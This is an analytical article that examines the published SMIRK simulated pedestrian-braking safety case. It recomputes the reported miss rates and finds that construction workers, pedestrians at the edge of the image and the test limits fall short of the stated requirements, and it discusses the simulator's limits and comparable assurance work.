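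Updates also undermine methods that accumulate counts. *CUBICS* gives old and new observations equal weight and acknowledges that this can make the estimate overconfident when performance drifts. If the developer discards the old counts after each update, there are again no observations of rare situations. In the BDD100K trial, 22 of the 24,650 pedestrians appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, every new version would need about 335,000 labelled pedestrians to reach the minimum of 299 such cases for a 1% limit.

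A cheaper method is to store the difficult recordings and run each new version of the detector on them. The labels stay valid because the pedestrians in the recordings don't change. This works for a detector but not for the whole car, since a car that brakes earlier would have recorded a different scene. Developers also need to keep adding recordings, because the model gradually becomes tuned to the stored ones.

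## A published safety case examined: the SMIRK braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Swedish companies and the research institute RISE built it to demonstrate a complete safety case for a machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the case, which follows AMLAS and includes all 34 documents the method requires. The code, images and test reports are public, so outsiders can check whether the results for each condition support the conclusion.

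### How the system works and where

The system works in four steps:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network reports one, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks the part of the image inside the box and rejects it if it is too unlike the training data.
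4. If the image passes this check and a few rules of plausibility, such as that pedestrians don't fly, the car brakes with full force.

The OOD detector is a second neural network, which compresses the picture and then rebuilds it. It learned to do this almost entirely from pictures of pedestrians, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the object is something else. It is meant to keep SMIRK from braking for things that aren't people. Borg and colleagues judge that missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily could each kill someone. But a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, and can do almost nothing about an unnecessary emergency stop.

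The ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a steady speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the case. The conditions left to test are mainly distance, speed, appearance and position in the image.

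### The requirements and the overall results

The table gives four of the six performance requirements and the results on the verification set of 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Pedestrian detector alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
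| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements concern position and processing speed. SMIRK has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and the largest error was 12.8 cm. It also has to process ten images per second, which it did easily.

With the OOD detector, every figure in the table is within its limit, but the 3% limit in the last row is looser than the requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in no more than one image, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. The measured 2.3% therefore passes the test but fails the requirement as written. Either the requirement or the test contains a mistake, and a reviewer would have to establish which before accepting the claim that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

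The first row understates SMIRK's performance because its percentages are wrongly calculated as the number of pedestrians found divided by the number of all images within 80 metres, including images with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3% this way. The correct recall with the OOD detector is 98.0%.

The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and during system testing. Unlike Pai with the taxiing aircraft, they don't derive the figure from an acceptable number of collisions.

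### 616 scenarios for each figure

The simulator's catalogue offers eight human figures. For each one, the researchers ran the same 616 scenarios:

- 280 in which the figure crosses from the left, at 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 distances
- 280 in which it crosses from the right, with the same variations
- 28 in which it moves along the road towards the car, at 4 speeds and 7 positions across the road
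- 28 in which it moves away from the car, with the same variations.

This makes 4,928 scenarios with people. Another 100 show simple shapes, such as cones, crossing the road. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, reports 200 shape scenarios but the same internal test results, so the change to 100 may only be a correction to the description.

The researchers divided the data by figure.

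| Use | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a good precaution because a detector that had only memorised the training figures would do badly on the verification data. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model also led the verification.

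The design has two drawbacks. Every figure follows the same paths on the same kind of simulated road, so only the people are new in the verification data. The results also cover only three figures. The roughly 69,000 images in the "male" stratum all come from the construction worker's scenarios. They are enough to measure precisely how SMIRK handles this figure, but they are weak evidence of how it handles men in other clothes.

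### The argument about children

Borg and colleagues report results for nine strata: the whole set, and near, far, running, walking, occluded, male, female and child pedestrians. The far stratum starts at 50 metres, and the counts show it stops at 80.

With the OOD detector, SMIRK missed children in 4,329 images, more than the other two figures combined. Borg and colleagues call this the "most troublesome slice" and divide it by distance. In 4,035 of those images, the child was more than 80 metres away, farther than the requirements cover. Within 80 metres SMIRK found 99.4% of the children, and within 50 metres it missed 0.81%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets its requirements even in this worst slice.

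Dividing the stratum by distance was the right response, because a distant child covers only a few pixels and a miss at 90 metres has little bearing on a requirement that ends at 80. But the worst stratum can stand in for the others only if it is worst by the measure in the requirement. The 7% limit applies to misses within 50 metres, and two other strata do much worse than children on that measure.

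### Pedestrians at the edge of the image

Nothing in this ODD can hide a pedestrian, so "occluded" means the pedestrian's bounding box touches the edge of the image. The pedestrian detector alone found 866 of 1,031 such pedestrians, a recall of 84%, so its miss rate of 16% is more than twice the 7% limit. Adding the OOD detector raises the miss rate to 22%. Borg and colleagues record the weaker performance in their log of erroneous behaviour and call it expected, but they don't compare it with the limit.

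The close-range and occluded strata each have 165 misses before the OOD detector acts, and each has 22 false detections. Their miss counts are also close in the internal test, at 172 and 169. Almost all the close misses were probably pedestrians at the edge of the image. This is consistent with the camera's geometry. Its view extends only about 8 metres to either side at a distance of 20 metres, so a pedestrian near the road touches the edge only when close to the car. If so, the detector missed almost nobody in the other 86,000 or so close images.

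A detection counts as correct only if the reported box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. The counts imply that a box with a poorer fit is recorded as both a false detection and a miss. Up to 22 of the 165 missed pedestrians may therefore have had a badly fitting box, and the car could still have braked for them. Counting all 22 as found would lower the miss rate to 14%, which is still twice the limit.

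The stratum also mixes people entering the camera's view with people leaving it. An emergency brake should protect someone who steps in from the side 15 metres ahead of a slow car, while someone walking out of view is usually out of danger. Separate miss rates for the two groups would show how much the 16% matters.

### The construction worker

The OOD detector increased misses far more for one pedestrian figure than for the others. The table shows the published results and a few differences calculated from them. The misses for the two adults cover all distances, but at most nine of them were beyond 50 metres.

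| Figure | Misses, pedestrian detector alone | Misses with OOD detector | Miss rate within 50 m, with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | About 9% |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | About 0.3% |
| Child, within 50 m | 46 | 249 | 0.9% |
| All, within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 | 3.4% |

Borg and colleagues don't give a miss rate for the worker within 50 metres, but it can be estimated from their tables. SMIRK missed 2,927 pedestrians within that distance, of whom 249 were children and at most 87 were the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 misses for the worker. About 87,000 close images contain a pedestrian, and each figure followed the same paths, so roughly 29,000 of them show the worker. His miss rate is therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit. The overall rate meets the limit only because SMIRK missed so few of the other two figures. It would exceed the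 limit if workers made up more than about three quarters of pedestrians, as they might beside roadworks.

One published table gives 2,927 misses within 50 metres, and another gives 2,972. The correct figure must be 2,927, because it matches the number of pedestrians found, and 2,972 is the figure for 80 metres. The tables also give two totals for missed children, 4,174 and 4,329. Only 4,329 equals the sum of the misses nearer and farther than 80 metres. Neither discrepancy affects the result for the worker.

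The worker's clothing is a more likely cause of this weakness than his sex, since none of the three figures in the training data was a construction worker. Being male probably has little to do with it, because the man in business casual had 99 misses in the internal test without the OOD detector and 109 with it. The researchers could check whether clothing is the cause by putting the same clothes on another figure and repeating the scenarios.

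The 9% figure could understate the consequences, because once SMIRK's OOD detector rejects an object, the object stays rejected in all later images. One bad image could therefore prevent the car from braking for that worker at all. The published results don't show how many of the worker's 616 scenarios include a rejection, but they do show that misses come in clusters. If the misses within 80 metres were spread randomly over the images, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share was 2.3%.

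Retraining the OOD detector with images of the worker might solve the problem. But the catalogue contains only one construction worker, so the researchers would then have no unseen worker left for verification.

### What the OOD detector prevents

The OOD detector prevents some serious errors, but the average number of false detections makes its benefit look small. Subtracting the images from the three figures' scenarios leaves 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, about 700 of which show the shape within 80 metres. In those 700 images, the pedestrian detector reported 306 pedestrians when used without the OOD detector. If no image had more than one false detection, the pedestrian detector mistook a shape for a person in about 43% of them. The published average was only 0.21 false detections per 100 images because more than 99% of the images it covered contained no shape.

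The OOD detector rejected every shape but also caused the system to miss 2,762 more pedestrians. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the operational profile. The test set contains over 200 images of people for every image of a shape within 80 metres. In a place with more traffic cones than pedestrians, the OOD detector would prevent many more false alarms for each person missed. The ODD allows no objects except a pedestrian, although Borg and colleagues also say that the shapes can appear in it. If the road held no other objects, the OOD detector would have almost no false alarms to prevent and would still reject workers.

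### Whether the 7% limit applies to each stratum

The requirement limits the miss rate within 50 metres without mentioning strata. Borg and colleagues test it on all pedestrians together, and SMIRK passes on that reading. SMIRK also assists a driver who is still responsible for braking, and offsetting a weak stratum with good results in other strata is easiest to defend in that situation.

Other parts of the safety case support the stricter reading. One robustness requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of their appearance", and another is that it must perform as required in all situations within the ODD. Borg and colleagues also applied the 7% limit separately to children when they argued that SMIRK was safe for children. If the limit applies to each type of pedestrian, it should also apply to the construction worker, and by that standard SMIRK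 as published does not meet its requirements.

It is harder to decide whether the robustness requirements cover pedestrians at the edge of the image, because they apply to pedestrians "captured in the field of view" without specifying whether that includes people who are only partly in the image. A limit for people who enter the camera's view in time for the car to stop would be more useful than including or excluding the whole stratum.

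Narrowing the ODD would be difficult in the worker's case, because the car would have to recognise construction workers to avoid them. Loosening the limit for workers would be hard to justify, since their job puts them on the road. The remaining option is to change the OOD detector, or at least allow it to reverse a rejection when later images look normal.

### Two collisions in 25 scenarios

The researchers also tested the whole system in simulated drives. They ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a shape instead, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% to the numerical settings. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

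The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios, but these count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. In one, a woman was 15 metres away at the start, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before hitting her. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it slowed only from 16.00 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting her.

The second result is odd because the two were about a second apart at the start, and full braking for even half of that time should have reduced the speed by several metres per second. The published delay between the radar's first warning and braking is zero. A late warning from the radar would explain both figures, because the delay is measured only from that warning. Measuring the time from the start of the scenario to braking would show whether the warning was late.

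These tests are unlikely to reveal the problem with the construction worker, who appears in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four repeats. If the OOD detector rejected the worker in 9% of first images, all eight tests would still pass 47% of the time.

Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions would occur at least once. But six figures and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. Unless the researchers ruled out some pairs as impossible, the coverage is incomplete. In about half of the scenarios, the recorded starting speed falls outside the range in the test plan. In one scenario with a child, the plan has the car driving at 15 to 20 m/s, but the recorded speed was 14 m/s.

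### What the simulator leaves out

The radar triggers the camera software, but the simulation hardly tests the radar. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, so a child reflects the signal exactly as an adult does. All the shapes share another, simpler signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

The images also lack the variety of a real road because, apart from moving clouds, they contain only what a researcher scripted. They therefore leave out the signposts, bushes and shadows that might cause the pedestrian detector to raise false alarms in real use. The car was stationary while the simulated camera recorded the training and verification images, so they don't show the view from a moving or braking car.

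Borg and colleagues report from earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. They recommend testing SMIRK in other simulators and comparing simulated tests with physical ones. Until someone does, the miss rates apply only to the simulator used.

The safety case covers only the machine-learning component. According to RISE's project page, *SMIRK*, the researchers assume that everything around it complies with ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. The page also forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles.

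### Comparable safety cases

Researchers still cite SMIRK. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), on cars controlled by models that combine vision, language and action, mentions it alongside work on safety cases for Baidu's Apollo driving software, a small research vehicle and highly automated driving. Examples with machine learning were scarce when the developers of a tool for managing assurance cases, which can cover security as well as safety, collected test material. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes the five cases they collected. Only one concerned a safety-critical system with machine learning, and it dealt with whether people could interpret the system.

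*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated braking system much like SMIRK. The researchers used an automated search to find its failures, but didn't write a safety case for it. The search varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. It found failures with small children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Some of these, such as those in extreme fog, showed that the researchers needed to define the operating conditions more precisely.

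SMIRK's data would allow a similar check on crossing direction, since each figure crosses in each direction in 280 scenarios, but the nine published strata don't include direction or crossing angle. The images are public, so another team could calculate results for both without new simulations.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a safety argument for a self-parking car that uses a learned object detector to trigger its emergency brake. The developers have to rebuild the argument whenever they update the detector, so the project uses software to gather the evidence and reassemble the argument. SMIRK's developers would also have to rebuild its safety argument after any change to its OOD detector.
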